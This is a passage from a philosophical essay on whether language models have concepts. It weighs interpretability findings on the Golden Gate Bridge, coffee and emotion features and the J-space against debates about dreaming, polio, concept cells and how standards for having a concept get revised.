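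Neither test shows that the model uses the feature. To test its causal role, the researchers fixed the feature's activity at ten times the highest value it had reached naturally, and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude normally answers that it is an AI with no physical form. With the feature turned up, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its orange colour, towers and cables. This shows that something later in the network depends on the feature.

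The feature never reaches ten times its natural maximum on its own, so the experiment is better evidence of what the feature can do than of what it normally does. Results for two other features help show what features normally do. One responds to errors in computer code. When the researchers turned it strongly down, Sonnet predicted that a program containing a mistake would give the output of a correct one. The other responds to code that adds numbers, and it was among the ten features that contributed most when Sonnet worked out the result of such code without intervention.

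### Coffee and coffins

Templeton and colleagues chose the bridge feature partly because it was easy to interpret, and say that it isn't representative. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated the tests on a smaller public model, Llama 3.1. A feature in the eighteenth of its 32 layers, automatically labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", responded to passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and responded more strongly to sentences closer to the topic. When they increased the feature's activation, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

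A feature in layer 29 had almost the same label, "references to coffee", but it also responded to "coffin" because it was tracking the letters "coff". The researchers gave the model a sentence about a funeral that stopped just before the word for what five people were lowering. Normally the model wrote about a coffin. When they turned the feature strongly down, it avoided that word and used others, such as "casket". Another feature, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, responded just as readily to exposure in photography, so it may have been tracking a word with several meanings.

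Ronge and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how common such features are. But the coffee label would have looked right to anyone who tested the feature only on texts about drinks, and steering would have seemed to confirm it. The strength of steering as evidence therefore depends on how well researchers first tested the feature's sensitivity and specificity.

### When a feature represents something

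Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic who denies that a feature *represents* the bridge even if it passes all three tests. The sceptic argues that any system that learns to predict a complicated process will contain states that correlate with parts of it, and that correlation alone doesn't make a state about anything. Tree rings, for example, correlate with past rainfall, but they aren't thoughts about it.

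Philosophers have proposed criteria that require more than correlation. Beckmann and Queloz report that Yetman and Williams both require a feature to play a causal role in the model's behaviour towards a thing, and require the model to exploit the feature in a way that explains why the behaviour succeeds. Ronge and colleagues use a similar definition from Freiesleben, on which part of a network represents a concept if it becomes active for instances of the concept and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. Tree rings fail all of these criteria because the tree does nothing with the correlation. The bridge feature does well on Freiesleben's definition. It does less well on Yetman and Williams's criteria, because when the feature makes Claude claim to be a bridge, there is no successful behaviour for it to explain. A better test would be to turn the feature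 off and see whether Claude could still name the orange bridge in San Francisco.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that features like this one amount to a form of conceptual understanding. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections. To predict text well, a model has to treat a nickname, a Vietnamese sentence and a photograph as presentations of the same thing, which it does by connecting them to one internal state. Human concepts have much the same function, so Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model has acquired a "functional analogue" of conceptual understanding. They distinguish this from understanding facts, which involves connecting one feature to another, and from understanding principles that explain many facts at once.

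Another proposed requirement is that a thinker be able to *misapply* a concept. On one view, it is enough that others can judge an application right or wrong, as people constantly do with language models. Davidson would have rejected this, since he required creatures to be capable of mistakes from their own point of view. On another view, error depends on function. If a state has the function of representing a particular bridge, then its becoming active for something else is an error, just as a heart that stops pumping has failed even if nobody notices.

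Beckmann and Queloz adopt Mollo and Millière's proposal that training supplies the function. A state gets a function when a selection process keeps it because of something it does, and training keeps the adjustments that improve a network's output. On this view, Claude's claim to be the bridge counts as a misapplication of the concept. It isn't an ideal example, though, because the researchers forced the feature on, and we don't say that someone who sees stars after a blow to the head has misapplied the concept of a star. The error would be clearer if the feature became fully active, without interference, in response to a photograph of a similar bridge in another city.

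The proposal explains why the bridge feature has some function, but not which function it has. The feature improved predictions both because it tracked the bridge and because it tracked writing about the bridge, and the two coincide in training text. On Butlin's account, pretraining alone would give the feature only the function of tracking the writing. Nobody has shown whether Sonnet's post-training also gave it the function of tracking the bridge itself.

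Even if the bridge feature represents the bridge, that may not be enough for a concept. Imagine a fire alarm with a smoke sensor, a heat sensor and a flame detector, any of which can switch on a single internal state. That state connects several signs of fire, is fairly specific to fire, makes the alarm ring, has a function, and can be wrong, as when burnt toast sets it off. But we wouldn't say that the alarm had the concept of fire. The bridge feature differs from the alarm's state mainly in its connections. When the researchers turned it up, Claude mentioned the bridge's colour and kind of structure as well as its name. Anthropic's summary also reports that the nearest features include ones for Alcatraz, the 1906 earthquake and Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, which is set in San Francisco. The link to *Vertigo* is only an association, but "it is orange" and "it has cables" do follow from what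 the bridge is. This is probably enough for the concept by Räz's undemanding standard, which requires recognition and some inferential relations.

### Shiny tubes and aeroplanes

Räz's standard is easy to meet, but he doubts that current methods can identify *which* concept a network has. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) discusses networks that classify images. One method finds the part of a picture that most strongly activates a unit and compares it with parts that a separate program has labelled. Results from this method suggested that a network trained to recognise places such as airfields and hangars had developed a detector for aeroplanes.

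The labelling program has a fixed list of concepts. If the unit detects something that isn't on the list, the program can only report the closest concept that is. Räz compares this to Bas van Fraassen's argument that the best of a bad lot of explanations may still be false. Letting people look at the pictures removes the fixed list, but the same part of a picture still fits many descriptions. Where we see an aeroplane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

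In another method, the researcher chooses a concept and trains a probe to tell examples of it from random other pictures. She can test any concept, but her examples don't determine what the probe detects. If all her photographs of trees show sunny days, the probe may be detecting sunshine rather than trees. Räz argues more generally that these methods specify concepts by their instances, which don't fully determine their meaning.

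The sparse autoencoder avoids part of this objection because it doesn't start from a list of concepts. But somebody still has to choose concepts when labelling the features. Claude 3 Opus scored how well texts fitted the proposed label, but a text about the bridge would also fit a rival label such as "San Francisco's most photographed sights". To distinguish the two, a researcher could check whether the feature activates on a repair manual for the bridge's cables, which fits only the first label, or on a postcard about the city's cable cars, which fits only the second.

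Templeton and colleagues did something like this with the feature for errors in code. They first saw it respond to a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in Python. To check whether it was specific to Python, they tried the same mistake in two other programming languages, and it responded again. To check whether it detected misspellings in general, they put "rihgt" into an English sentence about walking directions, and it didn't respond. It also responded to an instruction to divide by zero, so it wasn't limited to misspellings in code. They chose each example to separate two labels that had fitted equally well until then. Räz similarly recommends combining several methods and using artificial sets of examples.

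No series of examples can rule out every rival concept, whether the learner is a child or a network. But as with the haiku questions, we can't assume that networks make only the mistakes people make. Räz's objection is therefore a good reason to deny that the tests *guarantee* that a network has a particular concept. The objection matters less if we want only good grounds for attributing the concept, as long as researchers have tested the likely rivals. Räz himself thinks the methods provide evidence that networks learn non-trivial relations between concepts.

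### From a description to a word

Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to check whether many concepts are related to one another in the right ways. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), Xu, Zhang and colleagues used a reverse-dictionary task covering a large collection of everyday objects. The model reads a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and has to give the word. Llama 3 70B, a publicly available model trained only to predict text, gave exactly the expected word 79.5 per cent of the time after seeing one worked example, and 89.5 per cent after 24.

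To test whether the model was just looking up answers, the researchers included a misleading example that paired the description they were going to ask about with a meaningless label. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples for *other* concepts, it increasingly ignored the label and gave the right word, so it wasn't simply copying from the prompt. It might still have remembered some of the definitions from its training text, which would make it a little like Block's machine with its stored replies, though its answers got worse when the researchers scrambled the word order.

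Xu and colleagues then measured how similar the model's vectors were for each pair of described concepts. The pattern of similarities became more stable as they gave the model more examples, and the pattern after 24 examples correlated at 0.97 with the pattern after 120. The similarities also correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of pairs of words, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. For 48 of 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as animals and speed, rankings from the model's vectors correlated with people's rankings at above 0.5.

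The match was weaker when people had judged pictures. When the task was to pick the odd one out of three objects, choices based on the model's vectors agreed with people's choices 52 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 33 per cent, and the researchers estimated the highest agreement one could expect at 68 per cent, based on how often people agree with each other. The model did worst where people had relied on colour or texture. That fits the evidence from people born blind and suggests that text leaves out some of what sighted people store with their concepts.

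It would be hard to get 52 rankings roughly right by tracking shiny tubes, so this study answers part of Räz's worry. But Xu and colleagues only read the vectors without changing them, and they acknowledge that models don't necessarily draw on these representations when writing ordinary text. Models whose pattern of similarities was closer to Llama's also did better on other tests of language and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83. This doesn't show that the pattern causes the better performance, because larger models tended to score higher on both measures.

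### Emotion concepts

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) combines reading with intervention in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much later model. The researchers chose 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word in which a character feels that emotion. To get one vector per emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for that emotion, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed patterns that were also common in emotionally neutral text.

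Räz's objection applies here because the researchers specified each emotion through examples, and they accept that the vectors probably still pick up some accidental features of the stories. Their tests reduce the problem. They wrote twelve messages that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as one from someone who has been out of work for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice, and the matching vectors activated. They also wrote messages in which only a number changed, such as the dose of a painkiller the user had taken in milligrams, and the activations changed with it. Since the vocabulary stayed the same, a detector of emotional vocabulary couldn't have produced those changes.

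One result counts against specificity. The vector for "loving" responded to all twelve messages, including one about a colleague who steals credit. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that Claude was preparing a kind reply. That is plausible, but the vector would also respond this way if it stood for something broader than love, such as concern for another person.

To test the vectors' causal role, the researchers asked Claude to choose between two activities at a time, covering all 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players from the results of their games. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), while the correlation for the "hostile"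 vector was −0.74.

The researchers then added a vector to the model's activations while it read about half of the activities, and added nothing for the rest. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been level with its rival would then win about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" added and 15 per cent with "hostile" added. Across 35 emotions, the correlation the researchers had already observed for a vector was a strong predictor of the effect of adding it (r = 0.85).

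This is better evidence of a concept than Claude's claim to be a bridge, because the effect makes sense if the added vector leads the model to represent an activity as blissful. We would expect someone who applied that concept to an activity to choose it more often. A person can have the concept of bliss without feeling it, and the researchers stress that the vectors don't show that the model feels anything. But the vector may simply make the model more favourable to whatever it is reading about. To separate these explanations, one would need to compare emotions that are equally pleasant but should lead to different choices, such as calm and excitement.

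### What a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a search for representations that a model can report and reason with. The title refers to a theory of the human brain in which most processing is automatic and a small part becomes available for speech and deliberate thought. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), a blog post, explains the researchers' main tool, the *Jacobian lens*. (A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly.) The lens estimates how a piece of internal activity affects what the model eventually says, averaged over many contexts, and so identifies concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". The researchers call this set of representations the J-space.

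In an example from Anthropic's summary, once the representation of France is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. This is the kind of flexible use that the generality constraint requires, and it resembles Shea's view of a concept as a label that gives access to many other kinds of information. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions.

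The same experiments showed that Claude doesn't need the J-space to speak fluently, use correct grammar or recall simple facts. So a model might say that Paris is the capital of France without using the flexible representation of France. If that representation is the best candidate for the concept, correct answers to simple questions are poor evidence that the model is using the concept, as the studies of behaviour also suggested.

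The lens identifies representations by what the model is ready to say, so it may miss any concept for which there is no convenient word. This is another case of the bad lot problem, because the lens can only choose from the model's vocabulary. Outside scrutiny also matters, since Anthropic built both the model and the lens. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) provide some in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, where they find several points of close similarity with the human workspace. Their commentary draws on several rounds of exchanges with one of the researchers, and the report itself changed partly in response to their queries.

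### Matching findings to standards

Features are the parts of a computation. Researchers also try to trace how these parts work together, and they call a set of parts that carries out a particular computation a *circuit*. According to *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, Anthropic had earlier traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku for reasoning in several steps and for planning lines of poetry. Another example is the tags that models attach to people and cities to keep track of who lives where. For Beckmann and Queloz, a model understands a principle when it stops relying on memorized facts and develops a compact circuit that connects them.

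| Kind of finding | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, or a comparison of vectors | Similarities between described objects match people's | A necessary condition met, on views that require the information to be present; weak good grounds, since the model may not use it |
| Feature that is sensitive and specific | The bridge feature before steering | The first half of Freiesleben's definition met, which is necessary but not sufficient; better grounds if the tests excluded likely rivals |
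| Intervention on such a feature | Turning up the bridge feature, or adding "blissful" | A sufficient set met under Freiesleben's definition of representing a concept, and probably under Räz's undemanding standard if the right inferences follow; good grounds on most other views |
| Circuit | Tags that tie any person to any city | Part of a necessary condition met, the generality constraint read as a matter of degree; good grounds if the tagged items also pass the tests above |

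Only the third row mentions a sufficient set, and its conclusion holds only for someone who accepts the theory named there. Davidson wouldn't accept that conclusion, because these experiments don't show that the model has the idea of error. For someone who wants good grounds, the rows together give stronger evidence than a set of exam questions on a single topic, because the tests of sensitivity, specificity and causal role could each have failed for a different reason.

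### Right answers from the wrong place

Evidence from inside a model can also undermine the grounds for attributing a concept to it. Beckmann and Queloz describe *grokking*, in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then suddenly starts to get new examples right as well. Measures of its internal complexity usually fall when this happens, as though it had replaced a long list with a short rule.

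Suppose the task is addition. The network gets its training sums right both before and after the change, so we can't tell from those sums which stage it has reached. If we had credited the early network with the concept of addition because of them, we would have to withdraw the attribution once we found that it had stored the sums one by one. That shortcut produces correct answers to the training sums whether or not the network has the concept.

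In the invented test for language models, a pass raised the probability that a model has the concept from 50 to about 57 per cent. If researchers then traced the model's answers to stored copies of the questions, the model would have passed whether or not it had the concept. The pass would be no evidence either way, and the probability would return to 50 per cent. It would fall below 50 only if models that have the concept are less likely than others to rely on stored copies.

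They may not be much less likely. Beckmann and Queloz emphasise that models run crude and sophisticated mechanisms side by side, and people do too. For example, someone who understands multiplication will still answer 7 × 8 from memory.

Researchers can disable the shortcut and repeat the test to find out whether the model has anything else to rely on. Ronge and colleagues' funeral sentence is a small example. Turning down the feature for "coff" removed the word "coffin", but the model still wrote about a casket, so any concept of burials it had did not depend on that feature. If it had written about an unrelated object instead, such as a piano, we would have had much less reason to attribute the concept of a coffin to it.

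## Whether the standards can be revised as evidence accumulates

Philosophers proposed most of the standards for having a concept before anyone could read the internal activity of a language model. Now that researchers can, someone might propose a new one, for example that a system has the concept of a bridge if it has a feature that responds reliably to bridges and changes what the system says about them. The new standard might be a better way to answer the original question. Or it might change the meaning of "concept", in which case a positive result wouldn't answer that question. Norman Malcolm and Hilary Putnam had a similar disagreement about dreams, soon after researchers discovered a physical sign of dreaming.

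### Waking the sleepers

In 1953 Eugene Aserinsky and Nathaniel Kleitman reported that sleepers' eyes make rapid, jerky movements at certain times of night. According to Psychiatric News' *'53 REM Discovery Launched Study Of Sleep Disorders, Treatment*, they questioned ten people during 27 of these episodes and heard 20 dream reports. In 23 other interviews, when the sleepers' eyes had been still, 19 produced no recall of a dream. So people reported dreams about 74 per cent of the time when woken during the movements, compared with about 17 per cent otherwise.

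In seven cases, the sleeper's eyes had been moving but the sleeper reported no dream. Someone who trusts eye movements more than memory could say that these sleepers had dreamed and forgotten it. In *Dreaming*, Malcolm (1959) rejects the assumption behind this answer, that a dream is something the mind does during sleep and may or may not remember afterwards.

In *Dreaming*, a thesis about Malcolm's book, Dearden (1971) sets out Malcolm's argument, which starts from how anyone learns the word "dream". If each of us learned it by noticing something private, nobody could tell whether two people meant the same thing by it, or whether one person meant the same thing from one night to the next. But people do share the practice of telling dreams. Malcolm concludes that a sincere report on waking settles whether someone dreamed, and that it makes no sense to ask whether the report is mistaken. He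 still distinguishes the dream from the report, just as a sore foot is distinct from the words and behaviour that settle whether a man has one.

Malcolm tries to rule out the possibility of catching a sleeper in the middle of an experience by considering the sentence "I am asleep". A man can say these words in his sleep, but no court would accept them as evidence that he was asleep. If he didn't know he was saying them, he was asserting nothing, and if he did know, he was awake and what he said was false. So nobody could confirm that a sleeper had judged that he was asleep, and Malcolm then argues that the idea of making any judgement while asleep is senseless.

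A later survey, also called *Dreaming*, explains why Malcolm thought physiology couldn't help. Researchers pay attention to eye movements only because these movements tend to accompany dream reports, so the reports remain the primary test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming* adds that, in Malcolm's view, scientists who let physiology decide whether someone dreamed would have introduced a new conception of dreaming and stopped investigating the old one. Under the new conception, a woman could wake with a story about missing a train and learn from a technician that she hadn't dreamed.

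That would be a strange way to use the word, but Malcolm's way has strange results too. Dearden explains that, on Malcolm's account, telling someone he has forgotten his dream can mean only that he has no dream to tell. Malcolm also calls it "not quite serious" to say that a dog whining and twitching in its sleep is dreaming, because the dog will never tell us anything. Dearden objects that Malcolm relies on one test for dreaming and excludes others that people use, such as talking in one's sleep or waking in terror.

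Later experiments made Malcolm's position harder to defend. From 1975, Keith Hearne and then Stephen LaBerge asked people who sometimes know they are dreaming to move their eyes in an agreed pattern when this happened. Some did so while recordings of their brain and muscle activity showed they were asleep. Malcolm would presumably have denied that they were fully asleep, as he did for anyone whose dream includes a real clap of thunder. But he would then be using "asleep" more narrowly than most people do, and he accused scientists of doing the same with "dream".

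### Polio without the virus

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Putnam answered Malcolm in 1962 with the example of multiple sclerosis. *Brains and Behavior* (Putnam 1965), a paper about pain, gives the same reasoning in more detail and adds the example of polio. After researchers discovered that a virus causes polio, doctors said that some patients who had shown all the symptoms without having the virus had never had polio.

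Putnam thinks that "polio" kept its meaning after the discovery that a virus causes the disease, rather than changing from a name for a set of symptoms to a name for an infection. Before the discovery, some doctors said they believed a virus caused polio. If "polio" had meant only the symptoms, they would have been wrong, because the symptoms sometimes had another cause. Other doctors said that a patient with every textbook symptom might not have polio, and they would have been contradicting themselves. It is much more natural to say that these doctors were right. Putnam's explanation is that "polio" meant something like *the disease that is normally responsible for these symptoms*. People could use the word with that meaning without knowing what the disease was, and a better test for the disease didn't change the meaning.

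The same reasoning applies to dreams if "dream" means something like *whatever in sleep normally leads people to wake up with these stories*. Malcolm's first chapter suggests that people did use the word this way, since he quotes Aristotle, Descartes, Kant, Freud and Russell all treating dreams as things that happen in the sleeper's mind. He can reply that these were theories about dreams, not ordinary uses of the word. But ordinary speakers also say they dreamed something and can't remember what, so the theories don't seem far from ordinary usage.

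Putnam also warns against confusing what must be true for people to talk about pain as they do with what must be true for pain to exist. He imagines a community of "super-spartans" who have trained themselves never to wince or cry out. If everyone had always been like this, people might never have learned to talk about pain as we do, but they would still have felt it. Similarly, we might never have come to talk about concepts if people hadn't sorted things, explained themselves and corrected one another, but it doesn't follow that a creature that does none of this lacks concepts.

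Putnam admits that diseases and pains differ in some ways, since a man can have polio, but not a severe pain, without knowing it. Concepts are more like diseases in that respect, because a four-year-old can have the concept of a promise without knowing that she has any concepts.

Putnam's argument about dreams seems the stronger one, but it depends on the symptoms having an underlying cause. Doctors once diagnosed dropsy in people whose bodies swelled with fluid. They later found that heart failure, kidney disease and other conditions could all cause the swelling, and they now diagnose those conditions instead. Putnam's definition allows a disease to have several causes, but at some point it becomes more useful to drop the name. Philosophers now disagree about whether "concept" is more like "polio" or "dropsy".

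### Rules, calibration and clear cases

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker defend a view close to Malcolm's. They argue that to investigate whether something has a concept, we must first know what would count as having one, and that this depends on the rules for using the word. In their view, an experiment can't show that these rules are wrong, just as watching a game of chess can't show that bishops really move along the ranks. They accept that scientists can introduce new technical terms, but they object when scientists give an old word a new sense and then draw conclusions that follow only from the old one.

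That is a useful warning about language models. A researcher who defines "concept" as a feature that passes certain tests can't conclude that a model understands bridges merely because people who have the concept of a bridge understand them. But the view faces a problem that Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, raises for any philosophy that claims to settle what makes sense before science begins. If observation can't tell us whether the philosopher has analysed a concept correctly, it isn't clear what can. Bennett and Hacker could reply that they are only describing how competent speakers use the word. But we learn how people speak by observing them, and the speakers in this case disagree, as they did about the pigeons.

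Kristin Andrews thinks concepts and observations should correct each other. In *The Animal Mind* (2015), she supposes we start by treating a creature's flinching from something harmful as a sign of pain, and pain as necessary for consciousness. But a meditating monk may not react to a pinprick, and a mimosa plant closes its leaves when brushed, unless it is under an anaesthetic. We have other reasons to think the monk is conscious, such as what she tells us, and that plants feel no pain, since they lack the nerves that produce it in animals. So we revise our understanding of consciousness slightly and use the revised version to investigate further.

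This is a good description of how research often goes, but we can use the monk and the mimosa to correct the standard only because we were already confident about both. When a language model fails a test of recombination, we can't use Andrews's method to decide whether to revise the standard or our opinion of the model. It's also not obvious that her example revises a standard for *being* in pain. Someone who already took flinching to be fallible evidence of pain could accept everything she says about the monk and the plant and conclude only that flinching is worse evidence than they had thought.

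In his reply to commentators on his book, Nicholas Shea explains that he introduced concepts by pointing to clear human cases, the representations that make up our thoughts when we deliberate. He believes that thinkers can recombine these representations freely, but he doesn't make that true by definition. Our flexibility might instead come from a clever system of inferences between representations that each combine only with others of a special kind. Shea says we would then have been wrong about a property of the things we were pointing to, and could correct our theory of those same things. Gareth Evans's generality constraint, which many people find close to self-evident, would then be false.

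We often pick something out even though we describe it wrongly. If I ask who the woman with the umbrella is, and she is actually holding a walking stick, you still know whom I mean. So Shea can be wrong about free recombination and still be talking about concepts.

The harder problem is that Shea's examples belong to many kinds at once. They are mental representations, states of human brains, and products of human upbringing, and they often occur in conscious thought. Suppose a language model has nothing like a human brain, but has representations that play the same role in its reasoning. More human examples won't show whether the model's representations are of the same kind, because every human example has all the properties in question. We first have to decide which similarities matter. Shea partly accepts this. He thinks there may be one best way to define "concept", but that minds and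 machines may instead have the relevant attributes in varying degrees. Either way, he recommends saying which attributes one means and what they explain.

Edouard Machery goes furthest in arguing that concepts may not be a single kind. In *Doing without Concepts* (2009), he argues that psychologists have used "concept" for at least three different things. A *prototype* stores what is typical of a category, such as that dogs bark and have four legs. A set of *exemplars* consists of memories of particular members, such as the terrier next door. A *theory* explains why members are as they are, for example that dogs are dogs because of their parentage and would still be dogs if shaved. Machery thinks these have too little in common for psychologists to discover much about concepts in general. He therefore recommends that they drop the term and study the three separately, much as doctors stopped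 diagnosing dropsy and now diagnose the different diseases that cause it.

If he is right, it is a mistake to look for conditions for having the concept of a dog. We should instead ask whether a model has a prototype of dogs, whether it stores examples of them, and whether it has anything like a theory of them, and the answers might differ.

The best objection is that a person uses prototypes, memories and theories to think about the same animals. Someone who meets an unfamiliar dog can notice that it looks like the terrier next door, remember that the terrier bit the postman, and reason that this dog might have inherited the same temper. Something must connect the three so that she can draw one conclusion from them. Shea's labels in working memory would do this by giving access to different stores of information, and labels may be a single kind of thing even if the stores are not.

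Machery replies in his review of Shea's book. He explains that, on Shea's account, two occurrences of a label are the same concept because they are connected to the same lasting stores. But if people reason with labels by form alone, as Shea also thinks, then two labels should count as the same because of something about the labels themselves, not their connections. Shea suggested to him that labels might share a form only within one episode of reasoning, and Machery asks why they couldn't share it across episodes too. This is a difficulty for Shea's account of what makes two labels the same, but it doesn't show that there are no labels, so the evidence so far doesn't require giving up the word "concept".

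### Halle Berry in a mask

All four views disagree about what to make of the best-known recordings of single brain cells in people. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues studied eight patients with severe epilepsy, whose surgeons had placed fine electrodes deep in their brains to find where their seizures began. The researchers recorded from cells in and around the hippocampus, which is important for memory, while the patients looked at pictures of people, animals, objects and landmarks. If a picture made a cell fire, the researchers later showed the patient other pictures of the same thing.

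One cell responded to various photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, but barely to pictures of other people, animals or buildings. In another patient, a cell responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and the letters of her name. It also responded to pictures of her masked and dressed as Catwoman, but not to pictures of other people as Catwoman. Of the 993 single cells or small clusters that the researchers recorded, only 132 responded to at least one picture, and fewer than half of those responded consistently to different pictures of the same thing.

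Later studies found cells that also responded to a person's spoken name, and some that responded to the researchers, whom the patients had met only a day or so before. In 2008, Hagar Gelbard-Sagiv and colleagues showed patients short film clips and later asked them to recall the clips freely. Cells that had fired during a particular clip fired again just before the patient mentioned it.

Everybody already agreed that the patients had the concept of Halle Berry, because they could say who she was. The recordings provided evidence about how they did it, although Quian Quiroga's name for the cells, "concept cells", makes it sound as though he had found what having a concept consists in. The standards for interpreting that evidence were old ones. Allen and Hauser had required a representation of a thing that is separate from the look or sound by which one recognises it. A cell that responds to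 a face, a drawing and a written name, but doesn't respond to somebody else in the same mask, is good evidence of such a representation. Elisabeth Camp had required that a thinker be able to use a concept when the thing isn't there, and the cells that fired during recall suggest how people do this.

A new standard based on the recordings might require a system to have cells or units of this kind before we credit it with a concept. Henry Molaison, long known as H.M., lost much of the hippocampus on both sides in a 1953 operation for epilepsy. He could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but he could still hold a conversation, do crosswords, and recognise people who had been famous before the operation, so he plainly still had concepts. He is a strong counterexample to the new standard if it requires such cells to be in the hippocampus. If the standard allows them to be anywhere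 in the brain, the recordings provide much less evidence about whether people need them.

Having such a cell isn't obviously sufficient either. The Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*. In 2006 Stephen Waydo and colleagues estimated that a typical cell in this region responds to between 50 and 150 different things, out of the many thousands a person can recognise. In 2015 Matias Ison and colleagues showed patients composite pictures of a person in front of a landmark. Afterwards, some cells that had responded only to the person also responded to the landmark. So these cells may record associations between things as much as the identity of each thing.

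Bennett and Hacker would say that the person has the concept of Halle Berry and that no cell does, and nothing in the recordings counts against that. Andrews could point out that the recordings refined researchers' hypotheses about how brains represent people, since they made it less plausible that each familiar person has a dedicated cell. But this revised a theory about brains, not what it takes to have a concept. For Shea, the recordings are the kind of evidence that might eventually reveal the nature of the things he points to. Machery can ask whether a Halle Berry cell belongs to a prototype, a memory or a theory, but the recordings don't show which.

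Whether the name "concept cell" was a good choice depends on its purpose. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026) argues that the success of introducing, refining or replacing a term in brain research depends on the field's goals, and recommends making those goals explicit. The name is useful for distinguishing cells that respond to a person from cells that respond to an edge or a colour, but misleading if the goal is to explain what having a concept consists in.

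Because of the recordings, a unit that responds to the same thing across pictures and words is now a familiar sign that a *person* is representing that thing, so it was natural to be impressed by Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. But researchers found the cells in people who already had the relevant concepts, so the recordings show only that such units can occur in systems with concepts. To say how strongly the bridge feature supports attributing the concept to Claude, we would also need to know how often similar units occur in systems without concepts.

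Aserinsky and Kleitman woke people both when their eyes were moving and when they were still, and everyone accepted the sleepers' reports as a check on whether they had been dreaming. There is no comparable accepted check for language models.

### What it takes to revise each kind of standard

Standards that offer only good grounds are the easiest to revise, because we can do it by counting who passes a test. Suppose that mechanics pass a test on distributors far more often than novices do, but a researcher then tries it on a more varied group of novices, and many pass because the photographs give the answers away. Passing is now weaker evidence that someone has the concept of a distributor, but what it is to have the concept hasn't changed. Even Malcolm could accept this kind of revision, because the test was what Wittgenstein calls a symptom, and it has proved less reliable than we thought.

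We can't revise a necessary condition gradually as evidence accumulates. Suppose 99 per cent of the thinkers we confidently credit with concepts can recombine them freely. Free recombination is then necessary only if none of the remaining one per cent really have concepts. To decide whether they do, we need a reason for counting them in or out, which usually requires a theory of what concepts are.

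Chemists faced a similar problem with acids. In the late eighteenth century, Antoine Lavoisier held that all acids contain oxygen. Muriatic acid, now called hydrochloric acid, seemed to be an exception because nobody could extract oxygen from it. His followers kept the condition by supposing that the acid contained oxygen bound to an element nobody had yet isolated. Around 1810, Humphry Davy argued that it contained only hydrogen and chlorine, and that chlorine was itself an element. Chemists eventually dropped Lavoisier's condition rather than deny that muriatic acid was an acid, because it tasted sour, dissolved metals and neutralised alkalis like other acids, and later theories explained what acids had in common without reference to oxygen.

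Putnam can say that "acid" had referred to the same substances throughout, and that Lavoisier was wrong to think they all contained oxygen. But showing that he was wrong took more than failing to find oxygen in one sample. Davy needed an account of what the sample did contain, and chemists needed to be confident that it was an acid whatever it contained. We are similarly confident that blind adults have concepts, but not that language models do. Our confidence about blind adults is why their knowledge of colour, and of things they can't touch, like the moon, counts so heavily against requiring a thinker to have perceived whatever she has a concept of.

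A sufficient condition can be revised in the other direction, by adding a requirement that rules out a counterexample. A good repair reflects what was wrong with the counterexample, so that it also helps us judge other systems. The obvious way to exclude Block's imaginary machine with its stored replies is to add "and doesn't look up its answers in a table", but this doesn't help us judge a machine that stores replies to half the questions and works out the rest. A better repair would be based on an explanation of what was wrong with the table, for example that no single representation of cats contributed to the machine's various answers about cats. That explanation might be false, but it applies to systems that nobody had in mind when it was proposed.

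Parts of a theory can also become evidence for each other. If we came to accept that concepts are labels in working memory, finding such a label would be far more than good grounds for attributing a concept. It might be sufficient, as finding the virus became sufficient for diagnosing polio in a patient with the symptoms. Evidence would have changed the standard only by first persuading people of the theory.

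### Choosing the test after seeing the results

Since it is sometimes right to revise a standard, people who want a particular answer about language models can present any convenient change as a justified revision. An enthusiast can claim that a test a model has just passed was what mattered all along, and a sceptic can respond to each success by adding a requirement that the model doesn't yet meet. Both can do this honestly, because there are usually several reasonable tests to choose from.

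Choosing a standard after seeing the results can greatly distort the conclusion. Suppose a model lacks a concept and has a 5 per cent chance of passing each of twenty independent tests by luck. The probability that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. An enthusiast who runs all twenty can therefore usually find a test the model passed and make it the standard. A sceptic looking for a failed test is even more likely to find one. If the model has the concept and would pass each test 80 per cent of the time, the probability that it fails at least one is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 per cent.

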